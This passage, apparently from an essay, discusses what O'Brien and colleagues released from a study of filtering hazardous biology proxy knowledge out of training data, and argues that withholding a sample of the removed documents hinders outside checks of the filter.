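### What O'Brien and colleagues released

O'Brien and colleagues combined several of these options. According to their Hugging Face collection, they released 18 trained models, two revised versions of the WMDP biology questions, and both of their unfiltered training datasets, which contain about 410 million and 89 million documents. They also published their code but withheld the documents that the filter had removed.

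They defend openness by arguing that WMDP covers proxy knowledge, which they describe in their blog post as "not unsafe in itself". They add in the paper that their models are weaker than other open-weight models of the same size and that they introduced no new attacks. They also want others to stress-test the filtered models. The only reason they give for withholding the removed documents is "an abundance of caution".

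Releasing the models would have had a very different effect from releasing the sorted documents, so these positions conflict less than they seem to. Few research groups could afford to train such a set of models, and an attacker would gain almost nothing from them. The sorted documents would have been far more useful to an attacker, even though they are already in the public datasets and the knowledge in them is considered safe.

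The decision also meant withholding the filtered datasets, because anyone with the original datasets could compare the two versions and recover what the filter had removed. Other teams that want to train on the same filtered data therefore have to run the filter again, which is a minor expense for a group that can afford to train a model from scratch.

The loss is greater for people who want to check the filter. O'Brien and colleagues describe the kinds of documents it tends to remove, but outsiders can't easily measure how many of them were harmless. A random sample of a few thousand removed documents would have let them check this. It would have held only a few million tokens, a small fraction of the text that failed to bring the filtered models up to the baseline.
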